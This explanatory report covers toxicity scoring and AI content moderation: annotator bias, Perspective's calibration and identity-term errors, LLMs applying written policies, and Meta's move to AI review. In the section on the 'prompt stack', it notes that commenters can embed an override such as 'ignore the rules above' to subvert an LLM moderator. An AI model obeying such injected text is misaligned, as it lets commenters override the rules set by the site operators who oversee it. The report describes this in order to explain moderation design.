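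The benchmark has labels for six concepts. Reasoning, curiosity, respect and compassion are four of the seven bridging attributes. The other two concepts, moral outrage and alienation (portraying people as inferior or as outsiders), are warning signs. The benchmark has no labels for the remaining bridging attributes, which are affinity, nuance and personal story.

The comments came from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments posted on news sites between 2015 and 2017. Because the chosen qualities are rare, the researchers first scored the comments with an existing model and kept more of those that seemed to show these qualities. This saves money, but curious or compassionate comments that the model failed to recognise were less likely to reach the annotators. The benchmark is therefore weakest at revealing that kind of mistake. After the first batches, the researchers also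 dropped comments containing "Trudeau" or "Canada" to reduce Canadian political content.

The researchers hired people through a staffing agency instead of using anonymous crowd workers. The job was 17 hours a week for ten weeks, starting at $15 an hour. In an interview, candidates explained why they would give a comment a particular label. Those hired had three 90-minute training sessions, in which they labelled examples, discussed their disagreements and helped to rewrite the definitions. After that, the researchers stopped changing the definitions but met each group every week to discuss hard cases. Labellers had to get through at least 30 comments an hour, which gave them up to two minutes for the six judgments on each comment.

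Seven people labelled 11,973 comments, and each comment received four annotations. Under the published terms, the annotators' basic wages come to roughly $18,000. Labelling the 12,000 comments in the SFU corpus cost between $2,880 and $4,800, at 8 cents per judgment and three to five judgments per comment.

The extra money seems to have made the labels more consistent. The team compared its results with earlier crowd labels for five of the six concepts, and alpha was higher for all five, by 0.25 on average. It rose most for curiosity, from 0.19 to 0.63, and least for reasoning, from 0.31 to 0.44. (The results list reasoning as "constructive", which shows how loosely even one team can use these words.) But the team did not assign comments at random to the old and new methods, so differences in the comments or the people may explain part of the gain. People who discuss hard cases every week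 will also come to agree more, whether or not their shared interpretation is a good one.

The researchers also surveyed the annotators. Three described themselves as very liberal, three as slightly liberal, and one preferred not to say. All seven lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area and had a university degree. One said it was very difficult to stay unbiased about "very far right politics". Nobody knows how conservative annotators would have labelled the same comments. This is a serious gap in a benchmark for talk that bridges political divides.

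Even the definitions varied somewhat. The paper defines respect as regard for views that differ from one's own. *Bridging Comments Benchmark Dataset*, the page where Wheelock, Friedman and colleagues published the labels, defines it as deference or appreciation to others, or acknowledging another person's validity. A comment that thanks an ally is respectful only under the second definition. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective is closing at the end of 2026. This makes the difference more important, because anyone who builds a replacement from the published labels has to work out what they mean.

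### How annotators' politics and experience change the labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how much ratings depend on who the annotators are. They asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five were in African American English, and five contained swear words that weren't aimed at anyone, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Participants then answered questions about their politics and beliefs.

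More conservative participants rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive. The correlation was −0.37, so political leaning accounted for about 14% of the variation in the ratings. Scores on a standard scale of racist beliefs were a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.51, and accounted for about 26%. Black participants found these posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

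Conservatives tended to rate African American English and swearing as *more* toxic, so they aren't simply more lenient. The direction of the difference depends on the kind of comment, so a platform can't correct for its annotators' politics by raising or lowering every score a little.

The first study used only fifteen hand-picked posts, so Sap and colleagues ran a second that was closer to ordinary labelling, with 571 posts and 173 annotators. Six annotators labelled each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. People who scored high on the racism scale again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but the effect was smaller, and the researchers did not report a significant effect of political leaning for these posts. The evidence that annotators' beliefs affect their labels is therefore stronger than the evidence that party politics alone does. Jigsaw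 also lists a study of its own, which found that raters' identity significantly affects how they label comments about identity groups.

Judgments of toxicity also vary with personal experience. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Those who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were young adults and LGBTQ+ people. When Perspective rated content as 90% likely to be toxic, only half of the participants agreed.

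Kumar and colleagues then tried adjusting Perspective's threshold to suit different people. Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, while setting one for each individual improved it by 86%. People in the same group evidently disagree a great deal, and a platform can predict someone's judgment much better from how they have labelled comments than from their age or identity alone.

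### Choosing whose judgment counts

Suppose 80% of a platform's annotators belong to group A and 20% to group B. Shown a particular comment, 30% of group A and 80% of group B call it toxic. The share of all annotators who call it toxic is

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 24% + 16% = 40%.

A majority vote passes the comment, even though most of group B objects to it. In a jury with equal numbers from both groups, the share would be

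0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 80% = 15% + 40% = 55%,

and the comment would be flagged. Nobody has changed their mind about it, and the definition is the same.

Real projects rarely have every annotator label every comment. If the platform draws three annotators at random from the whole pool, each has a 40% chance of calling the comment toxic, and at least two of the three will do so about 35% of the time. The label then depends partly on which annotators are drawn. Using more annotators per comment would reduce this randomness, but it would also bring the share calling the comment toxic closer to the pool's 40%, so group B would be outvoted more often.

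*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) proposes letting the operator of a system openly choose the mix of annotators. The method uses a dataset that records which annotator gave each label, along with some of each annotator's characteristics. The operator decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics. A model learns from each annotator's past labels to predict how that person would judge a new comment. The system then draws many juries that fit the chosen mix, averages the predicted judgments within each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict. It also shows the operator how the jurors' predicted judgments differ.

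In the example, the comment is flagged whenever group B holds more than 40% of the seats. On a jury of 12, giving group B four seats produces a result of 47% and the comment stays, while giving it five produces 51% and the comment is removed. Because one seat can change the outcome, an operator who already knows which comments they want removed can look for a jury that removes them.

The same is true of ordinary labelling, where the jury is whoever signed up for the work. Gordon and colleagues' jury learning makes the choice of jury visible, so a platform could publish the mix and defend it. The defence will still be difficult, because the method can apply different mixes but cannot show which is fair. Seats in proportion to the population would give a small minority little influence over insults aimed at it, while extra seats for the people a comment targets would let them decide what others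 may say about them.

It also cannot supply opinions that nobody collected. An operator could not seat a conservative half-jury from the bridging benchmark, because none of its annotators identified as conservative. The results of Kumar and colleagues suggest that seats defined by demographic group are a crude way to represent people, but predicting individuals requires enough labels from each of them. It is therefore important to know whose judgments a model predicts well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examines this question for "perspectivist" models, which predict each annotator's judgment instead of a single correct answer. It relates their performance to how far annotators agree and how sparse their labels are.

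LLMs can now label comments too, from written instructions and at much lower cost. Developers still have to test those labels against the judgments of particular people. If they use the pooled majority in the example, an LLM that passes the comment counts as correct, even though four out of five people in group B would disagree.

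## Toxicity filters: from a score to a decision

Jigsaw's Perspective became the standard tool for scoring toxic comments. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, trace Perspective to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign that grew out of a dispute about video games. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and their definition of toxicity reflects this.

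Google launched Perspective in 2017, and Nieman Lab listed the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia as early testers. According to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, moderators at the Times were then reviewing an average of 11,000 comments a day, and the paper had comments on only about 10% of its articles. Use of Perspective grew to 500 million requests a day in 2021 (VentureBeat, *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*). Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* later reported almost two billion a day, with more than 1,000 partners and 18 languages. AI companies also used the tool to filter training data and test their models.

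Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw is not directly helping users move to another tool.

### What goes in and what comes out

A site sends Perspective a piece of text and gets back a score from 0 to 1 for each quality it asks about, such as toxicity, insult, profanity, threat or identity attack. Jigsaw also offered models trained on the New York Times's moderation records, with labels such as "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and "likely to reject". A former community editor at the Times told Rieder and Skop that the newspaper's tags were rather coarse, and that moderators had used a single tag, "inflammatory", for most rejected comments. Other news outlets then used the "likely to reject" score to promote high-quality discussion, so the Times's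 moderation habits influenced comment sections elsewhere.

The earliest version used the words in a comment but ignored their order. By 2021 the system turned each word into a long list of numbers representing how people use it, and a neural network learned which combinations went with which labels. Both versions scored each comment on its own, so "Go home" got the same score as a reply to a tired colleague and as a reply to an immigrant. Developers could send the article or the previous comment along with the text, but this did not change the score, according to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation that the software project Apollo published.

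Leaving out context can hide toxicity as well as exaggerate it. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* reports experiments in which people judged a higher proportion of samples toxic when they could see the context.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation leaves out. That is roughly 85 English words, and the comments that the New York Times highlighted in 2015 averaged 127. A commenter could therefore write politely about the homeless shelter for about 85 words, end with an insult, and get a low score.

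### How sites used the scores

Jigsaw let each site decide what to do with a score. The Spanish newspaper El País warned commenters before they posted, while Disqus showed moderators a tag. A browser extension called Tune let readers hide comments above a toxicity level they chose. Moderator, a tool that Jigsaw developed with the New York Times, let staff act on all the comments within a range of scores at once. Sites could also choose how long to wait for a score. Coral's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments* gives a default of 300 milliseconds, after which Coral skipped the toxicity check.

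Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because models always make some mistakes. But systems such as Coral automated half the decision, because moderators reviewed only the comments that scored above the threshold. Moderators could correct false positives, but would usually learn of a false negative only if a reader reported it.

The same documentation recommends different thresholds for different purposes. A site with few moderators might publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A publisher with a large team might read every comment but spend more time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is uncertain. The documentation suggests that researchers studying harassment try 0.7 or 0.9, and that developers filtering data for machine learning use 0.9 or 0.95, because low thresholds increase the potential for bias. A comment that scores 0.85 would appear immediately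 on the first site, but under Coral's default settings its author would see a warning.

### Why 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of harm

According to Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. This reading has some basis in how Jigsaw made the labels. Between three and ten people rated each comment, and if six out of ten called it toxic, its label was 0.6. Researchers have repeated the explanation. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, takes a score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten people would find a comment toxic.

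However, Hartmann and colleagues point out that the final scores do not correspond to how many annotators agreed. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half of the comments were toxic, a much higher share than on most sites.

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the label is right, so that about 90% of the comments scoring 0.9 really are toxic. Calibration depends on the mix of comments. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated on a set that is half toxic, and a site then uses it on comments of which only 2% are toxic. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 on the balanced set. On the site, those odds have to be multiplied by the ratio of toxic to harmless comments, which is 2 to 98:

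9 × (2 ÷ 98) ≈ 0.18, which is a probability of 0.18 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 16%.

A comment with a score of 0.9 would therefore have about a 16% chance of being toxic. This calculation assumes that the site's toxic and harmless comments resemble those in the balanced set and that only the proportions differ. But topics and slang differ too, so a site still has to check the scores against its own comments.

Even a perfectly calibrated toxicity score would not give the probability of harm. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of an unknown adult who writes to a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message is not rude and would not make anyone leave a discussion, but it could be part of grooming. The same words from an older sister planning a surprise present would be harmless.

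### A million comments

The rarity of toxic comments also affects how many of a filter's flags are correct. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 comments, of which 2%, or 20,000, are toxic. Its filter catches 90% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

- Toxic comments flagged: 90% of 20,000 = 18,000
- Harmless comments flagged: 5% of 980,000 = 49,000

The filter flags 67,000 comments, but only 18,000 of them, or 27%, are toxic. Harmless comments outnumber toxic ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are toxic comments. If the developers had tested the same filter on a set that was half toxic, 95% of its flags would have been right.

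The site can move the threshold. The middle row of this table shows the filter just described, and the other two rows use invented but plausible error rates.

| Threshold | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | Share of flags that are right | Toxic comments missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 19,400 (97%) | 147,000 (15%) | 12% | 600 | 0.21 |
| Original | 18,000 (90%) | 49,000 (5%) | 27% | 2,000 | 0.41 |
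| Higher | 12,000 (60%) | 4,900 (0.5%) | 71% | 8,000 | 0.65 |

This is the formula for F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

At the original threshold, F1 is 2 × 0.269 × 0.90 ÷ (0.269 + 0.90) = 0.41. Unlike an ordinary average, F1 stays low if either number is low, so a filter can't get a good score by flagging everything. The higher threshold has the best F1 here, but it lets through four times as many toxic comments as the original.

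Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which F1 does not take into account. Suppose a publisher thinks publishing one toxic comment is as bad as wrongly holding back four harmless ones. If a comment has probability *p* of being toxic, publishing it has an expected harm of 4*p*, and holding it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. The publisher should hold the comment when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 20%. With the balanced-set score from the previous example, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.92. A publisher that only warns the author might choose a much lower threshold, since an unnecessary warning does less harm than an unnecessary delay.

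The formula also helps interpret the best F1 of 0.33 for political incivility in congressional tweets. A filter gets that score if a third of its flags are right and it catches a third of the uncivil tweets, or if it flags every tweet and a fifth of them are uncivil. A low F1 can be partly due to the rarity of the target content, as the table shows. But 0.33 was the best result at any threshold, so choosing a different one would not have raised the score.

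### "And" in the definition, "or" in the labels

A better threshold also can't correct labels that don't match the definition. Jigsaw tells the public that a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Rieder and Skop quote the instructions to annotators, which describe a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". An annotator could therefore label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, or label a polite comment toxic because it might drive people away.

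The furious complaint about the council's Tuesday hearing is rude, so it meets the annotators' definition. But it might well bring more residents into the discussion, in which case it does not meet the public definition. A publisher who read only the public definition would reasonably expect Perspective to give the complaint a low score.

Such comments may be common. Besides the evidence that toxic posts can keep people on a site, Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which hostility towards the other side was the strongest predictor of shares and retweets on Facebook and Twitter. People who share a hostile post have not left the discussion, although its targets may have. An annotator predicting whether "a user" would leave therefore has to decide which user to consider.

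### The same text, a different score

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, using RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web texts that researchers use to test language models. Perspective had scored the texts before September 2020, and the team had it score them again in February 2023.

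The number of prompts that scored above 0.5 fell by 49%, according to the paper, although its published counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, so this was a general shift, not random variation. Rescoring also changed the order of models in a public benchmark. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place out of 37, although its answers had not changed.

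Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them all. A publisher who kept the same threshold could therefore have had a more lenient policy without knowing it. These prompts were not reader comments, so the effect on any particular site may have been larger or smaller. The new scores were not necessarily worse, because Jigsaw retrained the model partly to correct its biases. Some of the 10,000 prompts may have been false positives, but nobody can tell how many without human judgments of the same texts.

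### Identity terms and Jigsaw's attempts to fix them

One of the best-known biases concerns words for groups of people. In slides from 2019, Jigsaw showed that a model trained without correcting for this bias gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" a score of 0.46. Because people often attack these groups online, the words appeared disproportionately in toxic training comments, and the model learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

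To correct this, the engineers listed 51 identity terms and added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing them to the original 127,820 examples. They wanted the share of toxic examples for each term to be in line with the rest of the data. They then tested the model by putting different terms into the same template sentences. Rieder and Skop say that this works well for the terms on the list but raises the difficult question of who chooses them.

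Jigsaw and Google also collected better data. *Fairness matters* (Hutchinson, 2018) describes Project Respect, which asked LGBTIQ+ people to contribute positive statements about themselves for developers to use in training. In 2019 Jigsaw ran a public competition to reduce identity bias and released about 250,000 comments labelled with the groups they mentioned. But the documentation continued to warn that words such as "black", "feminist" and "gay" could raise a comment's score.

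The problem also varied by language. In an early test, AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* compared English, German and French versions of a harmless comment that ended "This is my story, as a gay man". Perspective rated the English version 30% likely to be toxic, the German 71% and the French 5%.

### Reclaimed slurs, dialects and languages

Members of a group often reclaim a slur against them by using it in a friendly or proud way. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, checks whether a system can recognise this use. It includes "We fought hard for queer rights", which is harmless, and "That's only natural for a queer like you", which is hateful. Its developers tested four systems, including Perspective. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four correctly classified between roughly 18% and 40% of the reclaimed slurs as harmless, and that the two commercial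 services did worst.

The same systems classified harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly slurs. According to VentureBeat, Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of comments that quoted or referred to hate speech to denounce it. Another study from 2021 found that the accounts of many prominent US drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because drag queens use mock insults to show solidarity.

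In 2019, a University of Washington team found that Perspective was more likely to rate tweets in African American English as toxic. Models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label these tweets offensive as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so part of the bias came from the labels.

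Jigsaw introduced a new generation of models in 2022, so the percentages from these earlier tests don't describe the service that is about to close. Later tests suggest that the problems persist, though most of them examine different systems. *How AI Fails* (2025) tested toxic-bert, an openly available classifier, on texts in two dialects. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for standard American English, and the average "identity hate" score was almost nine times as high for African American English. We can't tell from these averages how much of the gap is error, because the two collections may cover different topics. *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) tested Perspective itself, in research on abuse of US politicians, and found significant differences in its performance by race and gender.

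Perspective's scores also vary by language. In a 2021 test, it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable content in other languages. A publisher that used the same threshold for every language would have been stricter with German readers and might have done little to protect Hindi readers.

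Sabadin and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, which covered five open systems, from a simple keyword list to two current multilingual safety models, in eleven languages. Using pairs of harmful and harmless sentences like those in HateCheck, they measured how reliably each system ranked the harmful sentences above the harmless ones and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems fell short of the native speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but remained close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

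They also found that if an evaluation counts only false positives, the language a system understands worst can appear to be the most fairly treated. A system that flags almost nothing in a language will wrongly flag few comments, but it will miss most of the abuse. Similarly, if developers raise the threshold for a dialect that a filter flags too often, its speakers will lose fewer harmless comments but see more of the abuse aimed at them. To reduce both errors, developers have to improve the model, which usually means getting more and better examples from people who speak that language or dialect.

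Outside researchers can measure these differences in Perspective's scores. But Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, so researchers cannot tell whether a dialect scores high because of the annotators, their instructions or the comments they read.

### How bad was Perspective?

Perspective had many faults, but it was unusually easy to criticise because Jigsaw published descriptions of its models, training data and its own bias tests, and gave researchers free access. Hartmann and colleagues warn that nothing comparable exists for its closed competitors, and that the amount of criticism is no evidence that Perspective was worse. They add that their review may not reflect the situations in which Perspective worked well. In a test on a realistic sample of tweets, it was very poor at detecting hate speech, but did better than the models academics had built.

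The alternatives have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open model, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intention. OpenAI's moderation service is free, like Perspective, but OpenAI can change the model without changing its name. Other models take a written policy as input, so a site can supply its own definition of toxicity.

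A site that switches models also needs a new threshold, because 0.8 on one model's scale may correspond to 0.4 or 0.95 on another's. The safest way to find it is to have people label a sample of the site's own comments, then measure precision and recall at several thresholds. The sample has to be large because, if 2% of comments are toxic, 1,000 random comments will contain only about 20 toxic ones. A filter that catches 18 of those 20 could easily have a true recall anywhere between 70% and 98%.

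## Language models that apply written rules

Perspective scored comments using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, and publishers could change the score threshold but not the definition. With an LLM, a site's staff can put their own rule, definitions and exceptions in the prompt along with the post. Researchers call this policy-as-prompt.

General-purpose LLMs can apply written moderation rules, and several companies have also released specialised models for this that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons about a written policy that the operator supplies, then returns a label with an explanation (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*). Google's ShieldGemma also takes a policy but returns only a probability that the text violates it.

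Meta's Llama Guard is closer to a conventional classifier. It compares a text with a list of hazards and labels it safe or unsafe. In version 3, the list has 14 categories from MLCommons, whose working group included companies, academics and civil-society groups. Version 4 can also read images. An operator can put a different policy in the prompt, but this may have little effect. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested a Llama Guard model on posts from the social network Bluesky. Its F1 score was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from. Adding Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

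### How one clause changes the verdicts

Suppose the newspaper with the shelter story writes this policy:

1. Remove comments that insult a person.
2. Exception: allow insults aimed at elected officials over how they do their job.
3. Remove comments that say or imply that a social group is inferior.
4. Remove accusations of crime, direct or implied, that come without evidence.

The table shows the verdicts a careful reader would probably reach on three comments from the thread as the newspaper adds each clause.

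| Comment | Clause 1 | Clauses 1–2 | Clauses 1–3 | Clauses 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You clowns held the only hearing at ten on a Tuesday morning..." | Remove | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| "Only an idiot would put it there. Who on the council is getting paid for this?" | Remove | Keep | Keep | Remove |
| "...they are happier among their own kind." | Keep | Keep | Remove | Remove |

By the end, the newspaper has reversed two of its three original verdicts. Even two words in a rule can change a verdict. If clause 3 covered only comments that "say" a group is inferior, the polite slur would stay up, because its author never says so openly.

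On its own, clause 1 enforces politeness. Clause 3 comes close to Papacharissi's idea of civility, and the exception for officials partly addresses Young's objection that civility rules protect the powerful. An editor can switch between these positions in a minute. When researchers ask annotators what is constructive, the labels show where they disagree, but a prompt written by one person doesn't show which colleagues would have objected to it.

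A moderation model also receives instructions from outside the site's prompt. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack" in which the model developer's instructions take priority over the operator's, so a moderation rule that looks absolute may be only one of several layers. The model also reads the comment itself, and the commenter can try to override the rules by including an instruction such as "ignore the rules above". Some moderators keep their prompts secret to make this harder, but secrecy also prevents users from checking the rules. Neumann and colleagues expect that communities may reword their guidelines into rules that a model can apply.

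### Tests with real policies

Real policies are much longer than four clauses. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's and 26,000 in Meta's. They gave several models different amounts of Bluesky's policy and had them judge 4,000 posts. Two of the researchers had labelled each post, and a third settled their disagreements.

When given only short definitions of each label, the models flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. The researchers took these rules from Hive, a company whose software applies Bluesky's labels for sexual content, graphic images and self-harm. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so the benefit of detail is less certain for these labels, which matter most in an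 argument.

Gemini 3.5 with the full policy reached an F1 of 0.60 on 1,000 randomly chosen posts, and Bluesky's own system reached 0.22. The researchers judged that only 27 of these posts broke the rules. Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 and wrongly flagged about 15 others, while GPT-5.6 caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged none but caught only 12% of the violations. Site operators who most want to avoid false positives might still prefer it. With so few violations in the sample, the scores could easily change in another test.

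Long prompts also cost money. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for the 4,000 posts, a little over one cent each. At that price, a platform that checked a billion posts a day would pay about $12 million a day. The best free models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, both scored 0.52.

Gemma and Qwen usually gave a post the same label, but Qwen often labelled posts as safe when Gemma had labelled them rude. When asked to cite the policy, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Two human moderators could disagree in the same way. A more detailed policy gives a model more exceptions to apply, but someone still has to judge whether an exception fits the post.

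Adding an exception can also have unintended effects. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested older models on 300 posts containing slurs, some reclaimed and some derogatory. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. When the researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, the model's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. However, the average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model had become more lenient without getting better at telling the two uses apart. Leniency alone raised its score because its main fault had been flagging too much.

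They also gave general-purpose models fuller definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. With these definitions, classifications by GPT-4o and Gemma 2 matched the community's judgments more often, while those by Llama 3 and WildChat changed for the worse more often than for the better. A site that edits its prompt therefore has to test the new version on posts the edit should not affect as well as on those it should.

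An operator can also show the model earlier decisions, or precedents, instead of rules. In Majumdar and colleagues' test, this worked almost as well for Gemini 3.5, with an F1 of 0.59, but cost roughly three times as much and took roughly three times as long. *Case as Judge* (2026) develops such a system, in which the operator changes the policy by relabelling stored precedents. It argues against putting the policy in the prompt on the grounds that small changes in wording or presentation can alter the verdict on the same post.

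### The same sentence, seven systems

If the prompt does not define hate speech, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, left out any definition to see how much models' defaults differ. They built 958,500 hateful sentences from templates, combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and, in most cases, a call for hostility or harm. They added about 379,000 positive and neutral sentences.

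Seven systems scored the sentences from 0 to 1: four general-purpose LLMs, Perspective, and the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral. The average score for hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's service. Part of this gap may only reflect different scales, since Mistral's service flags texts that score above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40.

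But a difference in scale can't explain why the systems also disagree about which targets deserve more protection. These are the average scores for the same hateful sentences about two groups, for the six systems with published figures for both:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
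| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's service scored the sentences about Christians almost twice as high as those about "woke people", while Mistral's gave both nearly the same score. Scores varied least for sexual orientation, gender and race, and much more for groups defined by education, class or a special interest. One plausible reason is that nearly every hate-speech policy names race, but few mention "woke people" or people without a degree.

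The systems also scored slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people", differently. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave average scores between 0.86 and 1.00, and OpenAI's service between 0.02 and 0.14. Evidently, Claude treated the word itself as hateful, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the rest of the sentence.

Fasching and Lelkes measured how much the models disagreed rather than how often they were wrong, because no people had labelled the sentences. They are now comparing the scores with human perceptions, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. The models date from 2024, and template sentences are cruder than most real abuse. Agreement was fairly high in the newer Bluesky test, where every model received the same detailed policy. That suggests a written policy narrows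 the differences, although GPT-5.6 still wrongly flagged more than twice as many of the random posts as Gemini 3.5. A platform can therefore change what its users may say by switching models, even if its written rules stay the same.

### Meta's plan and the dispute about it

Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report in June 2026.

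The switch is part of Meta's wider move from outside moderators to AI. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy the new systems across its apps over the next few years. They would handle repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales. People would still design and evaluate the systems and make the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) adds that the rules are not changing, and that AI will have the main role only where it has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests.

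Meta reported in early results that the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports of impersonation by over 80% for the most impersonated celebrities. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. These figures are impressive if they hold up, but they concern offences that are relatively easy to define, and none covers harassment, hate speech or political argument.

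The rollout has been fast. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that, by late June, Meta said AI was doing 50% of its content review. The Decoder reports a target of more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

On 25 November the Guardian published complaints from Meta employees. They called the change a "mess", according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts that should stay. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. The employees are anonymous, and people who contact a newspaper may be unhappier than their colleagues, but they see cases that outsiders don't.

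Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when acting against content that breaks its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. The Financial Times had reported the same two figures in June.

Both sides could be right. Suppose human moderators decide 100,000 cases and get 10% of them wrong in every language. That is 9,000 mistakes in the 90,000 cases in well-served languages and 1,000 in the other 10,000 cases. If AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, the totals are

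7,200 + 1,500 = 8,700,

which is 13% fewer than 10,000. Meta could truthfully report the improvement while speakers of the less well-served languages watched moderation get worse. Only separate figures for each language and type of rule would show whether this is happening.

The percentages also don't show the starting error rate or the number of decisions. A 13% reduction could take an error rate from 10% to 8.7% or from 2% to 1.74%. If Meta's figure refers to the rate of mistakes, and AI makes 30% more decisions than people did, the total number of mistakes rises by 13% (0.87 × 1.3 = 1.13).

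Meta checks its systems for mistakes by comparing their decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, so a mistake is roughly a departure from how those reviewers read Meta's rules. The company also trains the models on past decisions by human reviewers. Comparing decisions is a sensible way to check consistency, but it cannot reveal a fault in the rules or a bias that the reviewers share.

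How common a type of content appears to be can depend heavily on how reviewers label it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, says that adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% on Instagram. Meta attributes this to better reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labelled the samples, so the posts themselves may not have changed.

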